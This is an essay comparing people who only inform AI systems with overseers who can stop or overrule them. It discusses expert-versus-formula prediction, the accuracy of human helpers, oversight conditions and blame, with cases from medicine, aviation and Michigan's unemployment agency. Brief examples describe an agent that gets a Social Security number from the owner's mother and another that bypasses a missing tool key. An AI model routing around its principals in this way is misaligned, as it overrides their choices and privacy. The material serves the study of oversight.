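# People as Sensors for AI Systems and People as Overseers with Authority

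## What separates supplying information from holding authority

Most AI systems depend on people while they run. An insurer's claims software needs photographs of a dented car. A driverless taxi that meets a blocked street sends a question to a remote office. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, stops to ask its user for a password or for permission. Engineers, lawyers and managers tend to call all these people a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers two roles with different powers. Some people give the system information it cannot perceive or does not have, and the system decides what to do. Others can stop the system or replace its decision with their own.

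In *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* (Noema, March 2026), Umang Bhatt writes that a clinician who signs off on a treatment plan is exercising authority, while one whom software prompts to check for a fever is working as a thermometer. The same person, with the same training, could do both. The temperature may even matter more to the patient than the signature, since a high reading can lead the software to a different diagnosis and a different drug, but taking the temperature gives the clinician no say in which drug.

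The clinician taking the temperature is in the *sensor role*, in which a person supplies an observation, a fact or context that an AI system uses in a decision the system makes. The clinician signing the plan is in the *overseer role*, in which a person can stop an AI system, overrule it or change its course, and the system or organization must comply. To *overrule* a system is to replace its decision with one's own. *Authority* is the recognized power to make one's decision stand against what the system proposes. *Influence* is wider and covers any effect a person's input has on the outcome, with or without authority, so a clinician who reports a fever can greatly influence the plan without having any authority over it.

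Computer scientists face the same distinction when they decide how to evaluate such systems. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) compares a video recommender with a program that assists a physician. A person can correct the recommender, which takes the correction into account but chooses the next video itself. In the medical case, a physician has prescribed oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the program suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician may keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or may change it, having not known about the diabetes. Both cases involve a person and a program exchanging information, but of the two people, only the physician makes the final decision. The paper calls the recommender a human-in-the-loop system and the physician's program an AI-in-the-loop system. Legal writers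 often use "human in the loop" to mean human oversight, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's usage.

### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) tries to clarify the vocabulary by distinguishing causal roles. It defines a *human in the loop* as someone whose contribution the process needs in order to produce its result. A *human on the loop* stands outside a process that produces results by itself, and can step in to prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

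The test is whether there would still be an output without the person. A compulsory signature is a gate, however routine, because the output has no effect without it. A supervisor who watches a dashboard without intervening makes no causal difference to that day's output, but Baum and Laux still see a purpose in the watching, since the supervisor would have caught a faulty output. Once the supervisor intervenes, the particular result that follows could not have come about without them.

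A person's authority can also differ from one process to another within the same system. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, which makes the driver a gate, and picks its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a switch. The car also brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver can't control the braking as it happens but may be able to set its sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux also count as a form of correction. They count a weekly audit too, though it can change only later decisions.

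Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out an older and better-known scheme in 2000. Its ten levels of automation run from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". On the scale this is one more step in machine control, but Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind, because a veto window, which is a switch, replaces an approval requirement, which is a gate. The change is clearest when the human does nothing. If software proposes a drug order while the pharmacist is at lunch, no order goes out at level 5. At level 6 the order goes out when the time expires, as if the pharmacist had approved it.

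### Being needed and being in charge

A process may be unable to proceed without a person who has no authority over it. Bhatt describes an insurer's AI agent (software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that can open a claim after a collision but cannot inspect the car, so it asks the owner to photograph the damage. In another of Bhatt's cases, a patient's agent identifies a possible neurological condition, books an MRI scan and asks the patient to attend. Once the scan arrives, the agent orders blood tests and books a specialist without asking again. The car owner and the patient are both in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but neither decides what the claim is worth or what the scan means.

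These people have some power because they can refuse, but refusal works only while the system has no other way to get the fact. Refusing to photograph the car stalls the claim, but it does not replace the insurer's assessment with another. Bhatt imagines an agent that needs its owner's Social Security number while the owner is in a meeting. The agent calls the owner's mother, who also has the number and usually picks up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that is writing a report on the economy and asks its user for the key to an analysis tool. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis so that it no longer needs the tool. Authority does not depend on the system lacking information. A clinician with authority over a treatment plan can reject it even when the software has every fact it needs.

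Two questions therefore need separate answers: does the process wait for the person, and can the person defeat the system's proposal?

| | The person can defeat the proposal | The person cannot defeat the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **The process waits for the person** | A clinician whose signature a treatment plan needs, and who may refuse to sign | A junior doctor whom a diagnostic agent sends to see whether a patient's legs are swollen |
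| **The process runs without the person** | An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can step in | A logistics manager who adds context to a shipping-cost forecast that software produces either way |

The table's rows follow Baum and Laux's distinction, and its columns show whether the person has authority. The clinician and the robot operator are overseers, while the junior doctor and the logistics manager are sensors. Of the two sensors, only the doctor's absence would affect the software.

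Baum and Laux would draw the line elsewhere. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone on the loop who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, so a required signature would not by itself make the clinician an overseer. They reason that a compulsory approver is a working part of the process and may click "approve" on every case without judging any of them. They see this weakness in Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, as worded, could be satisfied by a perfunctory approver. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight, and Baum and Laux think it may therefore protect people better. Their worry is fair, but it concerns how the clinician uses the power to refuse. A clinician whose refusal stops the plan has that power even without using it.

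### Four questions that classify a role

Real arrangements are messier than the table, and four questions help to place them:

1. Who starts the exchange?
2. Who frames the question?
3. May the person refuse the plan?
4. Must the system comply?

A person has authority over an AI system if they can refuse what it proposes and it has to comply. That authority covers more of the system's work if the person can also raise issues without being asked and decide how questions are framed.

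Initiative matters because a veto is of little use in cases that never reach the person who holds it. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that calls on people much as it would call on software. Each person has a profile covering their capabilities, information and authority, and the authority entry lists the decisions that need their approval. The paper states that the word "tool" implies no reduction of human authority. But the agent judges when the conditions for a call are present, so a case that it misjudges goes ahead without the person who could have refused. The warehouse operator can step in without being called, but has to notice the problem without help.

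Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles that an agent's user may have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An agent may ask a consultant what the finished report should achieve, but it shows an approver a format it has already picked and asks for a yes or a no. An approver who says no gets other formats to choose from, so the approver can refuse a format but can choose only among options the agent has drawn up. In the design that *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes for companies, the agent also writes the request to the human reviewer, including the proposed action, its confidence and the relevant context, and the reviewer starts from that account.

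In a hospital, a nurse can know that an AI alert is wrong and still have no right to refuse to act on it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukemia into account. But hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for any patient flagged for sepsis, and she needed a physician's approval to override it.

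Clinicians who are allowed to reject a software recommendation can still get into trouble for doing so. *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that California's governor vetoed a bill in September 2026 that addressed protection for clinicians who override decision-support software. State law still leaves professional judgment to clinicians, but they lack that protection when they use their judgment to overrule an algorithm.

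Compliance is the hardest of the four to judge from a story, because a refusal can succeed without being binding. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart, whose patient had triggered a hospital's AI sepsis alert. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and warned that the fluid could end up in the patient's lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. According to the copy of the story in the AI Incident Database, a physician who had overheard them then ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart's observation probably decided the matter, but Hart only influenced the order, which the physician had the authority to change.

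A person can also have real authority but only very coarse control. The observer Feng and colleagues describe cannot give the agent any input or alter its course, and has only an emergency off-switch. The system must comply with a refusal, but the observer can refuse only by stopping all of its work at once.

### What an overseer needs in order to be effective

A right to overrule is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives from that four conditions, all of which an effective overseer must meet.

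*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button gives an overseer causal power over a factory robot. For software that assesses university applications, being able to disregard the output may be enough. A broken stop button provides no causal power, and neither do actions that others in the workplace ignore by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".

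*Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. *Self-control* means that the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can destroy it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. *Fitting intentions* are those that suit the role. A racist who oversees an admissions system could have power, knowledge and self-control but use them to mark down applicants of color.

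Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given setting requires.

Causal power is related to authority but distinct from it. A passer-by can pull out a plug without any recognized right to do so. A reviewer may have the right to intervene but be unable to change anything because nobody reads their objections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists authority, meaning permission to intervene, among the things an overseer needs, along with skill, willingness and an accurate understanding of the situation. It warns that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so.

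Lacking a real choice seems to affect how people see their own role in an outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Because the result is about what participants felt, it doesn't show whether they would have overseen the drone any worse.

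### Both roles in one shift

The four questions apply to a decision, not to a job title, and one person's answers to them can change within hours. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows a fictional nurse, Susan, through a night shift based on the experiences of real nurses. A "virtual nurse", whose name and location Susan never learns, sends her to check on a patient at risk of falling. Later Susan checks AI-generated orders for another patient and suggests corrections. Whether she is an overseer at that moment depends on what happens to her suggestions. If the orders stand until somebody else agrees to change them, she has only supplied information. She has no authority over her own working hours. She had asked not to work that night, but all week she could find nobody on the staff who could override the AI scheduling system.

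Gaube and colleagues build this overlap into their framework, in which one person may fill several roles. In their example, a radiologist uses a diagnostic program to read scans, overrides its wrong outputs, and reports recurring errors to the people responsible for the whole system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that users of AI agents are in a similar position, because they pursue their own goal with the agent while also granting permission for its actions and judging whether its steps are safe.

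The two jobs can conflict. Sterz and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the manager cannot do both jobs well. Baum and Laux add that working inside a process builds familiarity with it and may make the person lose the critical distance that oversight needs. Where no one else can do the frontline job, they propose an independent overseer at another level of the organization, who looks for patterns across many decisions.

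## The case for letting people inform and the system decide

The main argument for keeping people in the sensor role comes from psychologists' comparisons of human judgment with formulas. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about predicting what individual people will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In *clinical* prediction, an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, while in *statistical* prediction, a formula combines the facts the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the expert.

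Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) explain in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that "statistical" and "clinical" describe how someone combines the facts, whatever their source. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is anxious can be one of the inputs to a formula. Meehl's result therefore doesn't make the expert unnecessary, because the expert may still supply much of what the formula uses.

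### Noticing and combining

The best-known explanation of the result comes from Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes writes that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it", where coding means turning an observation into a score. Dawes cites a 1972 study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors scored particular features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. But a statistical model that used their feature scores did predict survival, which suggests that the doctors had identified features that mattered but combined them badly.

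The formula can be very simple. The psychology department at the University of Oregon had three facts about each of its graduate students: an exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college. Dawes compared several ways of predicting how the faculty would later rate these students, measuring each by its correlation with the later ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, though Dawes could check this for only 23 of the 111 students. A formula with statistically fitted weights had a correlation of 0.38. Putting the three facts on a common scale and adding them with equal weights gave 0.48.

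Formulas also benefit from being consistent. Researchers have fitted formulas to imitate experts' past judgments, and these formulas usually predict better than the experts themselves. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) explains that judges change their weights from one case to the next, for instance by giving past accomplishments more weight for one job candidate than for another. On average these adjustments make predictions worse, even though they feel like insight.

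*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples from hiring and university admissions. For job performance, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions, even though the experts knew the jobs and often had more information. The gap was smaller for career advancement (0.42 against 0.36) and close to zero for academic outcomes other than grades (0.47 against 0.46).

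In medicine the evidence is less one-sided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) reviews 41 studies that compared clinicians with models at predicting patients' outcomes. The clinicians distinguished patients who would have a given outcome from those who wouldn't about as well as the models did, and sometimes better. The reviewers judged 39 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence in the clinicians' favor, but it is a reason not to treat Meehl's result as a law. A doctor at the bedside may also see things that the model has no input for, a problem Meehl raised in 1954.

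### The broken leg

Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 0.9 probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. If the family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would lower that estimate. The formula may be right about professors of that age and temperament in general, but it doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data behind it.

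This is a significant concession to human judgment. A person can recognize that a fact is decisive even though nobody listed it in advance, and without statistics on how often people with broken legs go out. If the person may overrule the formula, they can correct the forecast.

Defenders of formulas accept the broken-leg example but doubt that people can tell which cases are real exceptions. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that experts who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. They also argued that a special ability to observe something is different from a special ability to predict from it. A later meta-analysis of human-AI combinations tests a similar claim on people who work with modern systems. Kuncel and colleagues cite research showing that judges usually add little or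 nothing to what a formula gets from the same information.

Such averages are a poor guide to rare cases, though. If a broken leg turns up once in a thousand forecasts, spotting it will hardly change a correlation, however much it matters in that case. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. Nobody had found a clinician who did better than the formula overall, and Dawes cites this as an example of resistance to a superior method. The staff may still have been right about the errors they saw.

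In the sensor role, such staff can report what they notice but cannot replace the forecast. The person reports the broken leg, and the system revises its prediction. This works only if the system can take in a kind of fact that its designers did not foresee. Meehl's formula could not do this. A language model can at least read a note about a leg, but it must then determine how reliable the note is.

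### People as observation providers

Roboticists have worked out mathematically how much a system should trust what people tell it. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, consider robots that lose track of where they are in an office building because of imprecise sensors and crowds. Many earlier robots relied on a supervisor who was always available, always right, and told them what to do. The robots in this paper instead ask people in nearby offices, called "observation providers," who can tell a robot where it is but not which way to go.

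The mathematical framework is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It describes a decision-maker that cannot see the true state of the world. The robot holds a probability for each place it might be, updates those probabilities after every observation, and picks actions that earn the most reward on average over time. Rosenthal and colleagues add one more action, asking for help, and describe each person with three numbers:

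- *Availability* is the probability that the person answers at all.
- *Accuracy* is the probability that an answer, if one comes, is correct.
- *Cost of asking* is the reward the robot gives up when the person answers, which stands for the person's time and the interruption.

If someone has an availability of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.9, the robot has a 63% chance of getting a correct answer, a 7% chance of a wrong one and a 30% chance of no answer. The model includes no penalty for silence, on the assumption that an unanswered request bothers nobody.

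A robot can take many readings from a noisy electronic sensor and average out the errors, but Rosenthal and colleagues assume that a person asked the same question again will give the same answer. A robot that gets no reply should therefore stop asking and take the best action it can without help.

These numbers affect where the robot goes as well as whom it asks. Rosenthal and colleagues collected data on who was available in 78 offices in their building and used them to plan a route to a laboratory. The route was longer than the shortest one but passed more people who were likely to be in.

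### What an answer is worth

A system can calculate the value of a person's answer. In an invented example, a delivery robot believes the path ahead is clear with probability 0.7. Going earns 1 if the path is clear and loses 10 if it is blocked, while waiting earns 0. Without help, going is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 on average, so the robot waits.

Now suppose the robot can ask a person whether the path is clear, and the person's answer is right 95% of the time. The robot will go if the person says "clear" and wait otherwise. The path is clear and the person says so in 0.7 × 0.95 = 66.5% of cases, which earn 1 each. The path is blocked and the person wrongly says "clear" in 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5% of cases, which lose 10 each. The average is 0.665 − 0.15 = 0.515. Since waiting would have earned 0, the answer is worth about 0.5, and the robot should ask if asking reduces its score by less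 than that.

For a person with accuracy *a*, the same sum comes to 0.7*a* − 3(1 − *a*), or 3.7*a* − 3. This is positive only if *a* is above about 0.81. Below that, the robot should wait even after hearing "clear", so the answer cannot improve its decision and there is no point in paying for it. (Someone who was wrong more than 81% of the time would be useful again, because the robot could do the opposite of what they suggested.)

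So a person who is right 80% of the time has no influence on this robot, but the robot goes exactly when a person who is right 95% of the time says "clear". Neither person has the authority to make the robot believe them, so their influence depends on its estimate of their accuracy, which may be wrong. If the robot puts the 95% person at 80%, it waits whatever they say and gives up 0.515 each time. If it puts a 70% person at 95%, it acts on their word and loses about 0.4 per question on average.

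A robot can learn these estimates on the job, but only by asking. Rosenthal and colleagues simulated a robot that had two potential helpers, available 70% and 40% of the time, and initially assumed that neither would ever answer. A version that always took the action it rated best learned very slowly, because its initial plan did not include asking anyone. Their own algorithm sometimes tried actions at random, and after 5,000 runs it estimated the helpers' availability at 67% and 41%. Experimenting lowered its average reward to 3.0, compared with 4.7 for the version that never experimented, though that version did very badly when it happened to start on the path with the less available helper.

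The learned estimates can also be unfair to people. A robot that can't determine its location for certain also can't be certain which person it has asked. Rosenthal and colleagues note that if one helper always answers and another never does, the robot will count some of the unanswered requests against the helper who always answers.

A system can process advice in the same way. In *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions* (2022), a person or another machine suggests an action, and the system weighs the suggestion as evidence about the state of the world before choosing its own action. In simulations this improved performance, even when some suggestions were poor. The method assumes that both parties have the same goal. The off-switch game, discussed later, concerns what happens when a system treats a shutdown command as evidence in this way.

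### The practical advantages

The most obvious saving is in staff. Rosenthal and colleagues argue that as robots become more common, employing a supervisor for each one will be infeasible, but people who already work in a building can answer an occasional question. Remote assistance for driverless cars is similar in that off-site staff answer a vehicle's questions while its software keeps control of the driving.

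The sensor role can also be faster, because the system needs no approval for its decisions and stops only for facts it lacks. It also spares people from having to watch for rare failures, a job in which an overseer's mind can wander during an uneventful shift, as in an example from Sterz and colleagues. People in the sensor role can do other work until the system asks them a question.

Dawes thinks that consistency makes formulas both more accurate and ethically superior for important social decisions. In 1970 he proposed that a University of Oregon committee use a point system to divide cuts in graduate fellowships among departments. He was told that human judgment could not be systematized. Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realized that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

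### When the objective is wrong

All these calculations take the objective as given. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition, because the rules for evaluating predictions already determine which procedure is best. For example, if the score is the share of correct forecasts over many similar cases, nobody can beat a rule that always predicts the most frequent outcome for each kind of case, provided the frequencies stay the same. Recht adds that Meehl's problems need a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Outscoring people under those conditions doesn't show that the score measured the right thing.

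Medical diagnosis illustrates the difficulty. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between rules and clinicians largely to how readily each classifies a case as positive. A doctor who is quicker to suspect disease misses fewer sick patients but alarms more healthy ones. Which method is preferable depends on a value judgment about how good it is to catch a case and how bad it is to raise a false alarm.

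In the robot example, the designer set the penalty for entering a blocked path at 10. Suppose it should be 100, because the obstacle may be a small child. If the person who is right 95% of the time says the path is clear, going is then worth 0.665 − 0.015 × 100 = −0.835, and the robot should wait unless the person is right at least about 98% of the time. But its objective still uses 10, so it goes. The person has answered honestly and as accurately as before. They might well think that a 5% chance of error is too high with children nearby, but the robot asked only whether the path was clear.

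Supporters of formulas answer that people can set the aims separately. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that these caused far worse injuries. Each side had ballistics experts argue its case. According to Dawes, the researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and arrived at three considerations: stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on how much each should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally in the formula. The bullet with the best overall score stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it.

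The ballistics experts acted somewhat like sensors, and the decision seems to have been better for it. However, the policymakers had chosen what to measure, and the result needed the council's approval. The Denver case is good evidence for limiting experts to questions of fact when other people have authority over the aims, but it doesn't support a system whose aims nobody can change.

### When the system doesn't ask

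A system with the right objective can still fail to ask. Suppose asking lowers the delivery robot's payoff by 0.1, and its outdated map gives a 0.99 probability that the path is clear when the true figure is 0.7. The robot calculates that going without help is worth 0.89 and that an answer from the person who is right 95% of the time would add less than 0.05. Because that gain is smaller than the 0.1 it would lose by asking, it goes without asking, and its actual average payoff is −2.3. The formula for the professor has the same weakness, since a confident forecast of 0.9 gives no reason to check whether the professor has a broken leg.

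Strong test results don't show whether a system can detect when it needs a person. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) examines medical AI whose inputs include what clinicians have already done. If a worried doctor orders a test, the model can use the order as a sign that something may be wrong, even though nobody has asked the doctor anything. Actions that merely follow a routine protocol carry no such signal. Where the signal exists, it can really improve the model's predictions, but the improvement isn't evidence that the model would have detected the illness before the doctor did. If a hospital then used the model to decide which patients a doctor should examine, doctors would see fewer patients and order fewer of these tests, which could make the model's predictions worse.

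## The case that someone must be able to stop or overrule the system

A system requests human input only when it detects a need for it, and even an accurate answer won't correct a wrong objective. Both problems are reasons to let someone overrule the system. But people also call for human involvement for reasons that have little to do with good decisions, such as having someone to complain to or sue.

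Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require a person in an automated decision:

- *Corrective*: fixing errors, adapting a result to unusual circumstances or countering bias.
- *Resilience*: taking over or shutting the system down when it malfunctions.
- *Justificatory*: giving reasons for a decision.
- *Dignitary*: treating the people affected as people, not as data.
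- *Accountability*: answering for the outcome, legally or morally.
- *Stand-in*: showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
- *Friction*: slowing the process down.
- *Warm body*: preserving a human job.
- *Interface*: helping people use the system.

Several of these roles need no authority. A clerk who types an applicant's answers into a program fills the interface role without any say in the result. Crootof and colleagues note that a person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who justifies it must understand how the system reached it but doesn't need the power to change it. Someone whose job is to take the blame only has to be present. The call to keep a human in the loop therefore doesn't by itself justify having an overseer with authority.

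### Errors the system cannot detect

Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to find fraud. It flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many did not check, and charged them with fraud if they didn't reply. It then took money from their wages and tax refunds, all without an employee's involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud findings were wrong.

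The comparison is rough, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. Human review also worked poorly, since 44% of the accusations it let through were false. But the case shows what can go wrong when people have only the sensor role. MIDAS asked the accused for information and treated their silence as a reason to proceed. Nobody was in a position to notice that thousands of people weren't answering and ask why. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

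This argument works only if the overseer can find the error without relying on the system, such as by making a phone call or looking at the patient, and has the power to act on it. An example from Crootof and colleagues resembles Meehl's broken leg. Software calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion, but the physician knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. If the software has no field for this, the physician must set the result aside.

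Supporters of oversight often present it as a sensible division of labor, in which machines supply speed and consistency and people supply flexibility. Engineers have made lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" since the 1950s. Crootof and colleagues call reliance on such lists the "MABA-MABA trap", after the initials. They object that combining a person and a machine changes what both of them do. A pilot who used to fly the plane, for instance, now has to monitor an autopilot. A slow human may end up holding back fast software, or rigid software may prevent the human from responding to the situation.

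The Boeing 737 Max is their most serious example. Its automated flight-control system could push the plane's nose down, and Boeing did not give pilots adequate information or training about it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In principle the pilots could correct the software, but nobody had designed the aircraft and the training to let them do so in time.

The warning also applies to the case for the sensor role, which rests on its own "better at" list, with people better at noticing things and formulas better at combining information. Both roles should be judged by how well people and the system perform together. Later sections cover tests of whether reviewers catch errors.

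### Objectives that better information cannot fix

Some failures would remain even if the system knew every relevant fact, because to automate a decision, an institution has to replace what it cares about with something a computer can calculate. When this happens, "need becomes a predicted cost", as Ji (2026) writes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*.

Suppose a clinic has one free place in a care program and wants to give it to the patient who needs it most. Its software ranks patients by the predicted cost of their treatment next year. Patient A is moderately ill and well insured, and her treatment will cost $12,000. Patient B is much sicker but lives far from any hospital, so she will receive only $7,000 worth of treatment. At first the software has little data on either patient, so it predicts $10,000 for both and breaks the tie at random, which gives B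 an even chance of getting the place.

A nurse then reports that B keeps missing appointments because of the distance. The report is accurate and relevant to cost, so the software lowers its forecast for B. The forecast is now better, but the decision is worse because A gets the place every time.

More information, used correctly, cannot lower a decision-maker's expected score on its own objective, but it can lower the score on a different one. Here the clinic cares about need while the software maximizes cost, so with perfect forecasts the software would be certain to choose the wrong patient. B needs someone who can put B first regardless of the ranking.

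Overruling the software helps B but leaves the next patient in the same position. A lasting correction needs someone who can change what the software ranks by, and that person may work far from the clinic. Crootof and colleagues also point out that bias can appear in results that are statistically accurate but conflict with social values. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may never notice the pattern.

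The overseer's aims may be no better than the system's. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. If a system's objective is wrong, someone should have the power to contest it, but that doesn't mean any particular official should make the final decision. In the Denver bullet case, elected politicians approved the aims in public, which is a better safeguard than one reviewer's conscience.

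### Someone who can answer

Ji complains that debates about oversight focus on whether the professional using the system, such as a judge or caseworker, exercises sound judgment. In Ji's view, they should also cover whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Someone refused parole, for example, may want to know the reasons before deciding whether to accept the refusal or challenge it.

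Software often cannot give such reasons in a way that satisfies people. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved, although how the data was gathered mattered far more. Some European legal scholars go further and argue that a machine's judgment on an important matter reduces a person to a data profile and so violates their dignity. On this view, having a human decision-maker is valuable in itself. A more modest version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, values the human for what they do, such as listening to the person's account and considering it.

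The modest version is easier to defend because its failures are visible. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only tell people "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk is human and polite, but having a clerk there does not restore anyone's dignity.

This argument does not require everyone who answers the public to have authority over the result. An official who can explain a decision but not change it still helps if the explanation reveals a mistake and someone else must hear an appeal. But if nobody can change the decision, the person affected cannot get the mistake corrected, even if they understand why they lost.

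### Blame and control

If a person really controls a decision, it is fair to hold them responsible for it. Crootof and colleagues set a demanding standard for such control, requiring that the person have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A physician who treats a program's recommendation as one consideration among several may meet this standard. By the same reasoning, a person who does not meet it should not be held responsible, but organizations often hold them responsible anyway.

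Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation and accountability, calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought or deployed it.

In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the ship's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and allowed control of the steering to pass from one station to another without the helmsmen realizing. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then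 committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version on its destroyers. The captain had as much formal authority as anyone can have on a ship, but he did not understand what his order would do.

Confirmation prompts can produce the same result on a small scale. For example, software might propose payments to suppliers and require a clerk to confirm each one. The clerk sees a name and an amount but not the invoice, and confirms 300 payments in an eight-hour day, or about one every minute and a half. If one payment goes to a fraudster, the log shows the clerk's name and the time of the approval, and the software's maker can point out that a human authorized the transfer.

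The clerk had the authority to stop the payment by clicking "no". But the employer decided how many prompts the clerk saw, and the software's designers decided what each one showed. More prompts would make matters worse, because each one adds a record of consent and leaves the clerk less attention for the others. How a court would divide liability depends on the jurisdiction and the contracts. Crootof and colleagues report that American judges regularly hold the human in the loop liable for accidents involving robots, rather than the robotic system or more distant decision-makers.

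Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a precise way to describe how little the clerk can do. They borrow the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a program that can pause and obtain an answer from an outside source. Here the outside source is a person. A question to the person counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and bringing the program to a halt does not count as an output. This gives three kinds of arrangement:

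- In *trivial monitoring*, the program asks no real queries. The person can stop it but cannot otherwise affect what it produces.
- In *endpoint action*, the program asks one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction*, the program asks more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance.

With a route planner, trivial monitoring means taking or ignoring the one route it offers. Endpoint action means picking from several routes. In involved interaction, a driver who wants to visit a sibling answers questions about the trip, and the planner may suggest taking the train or going another day.

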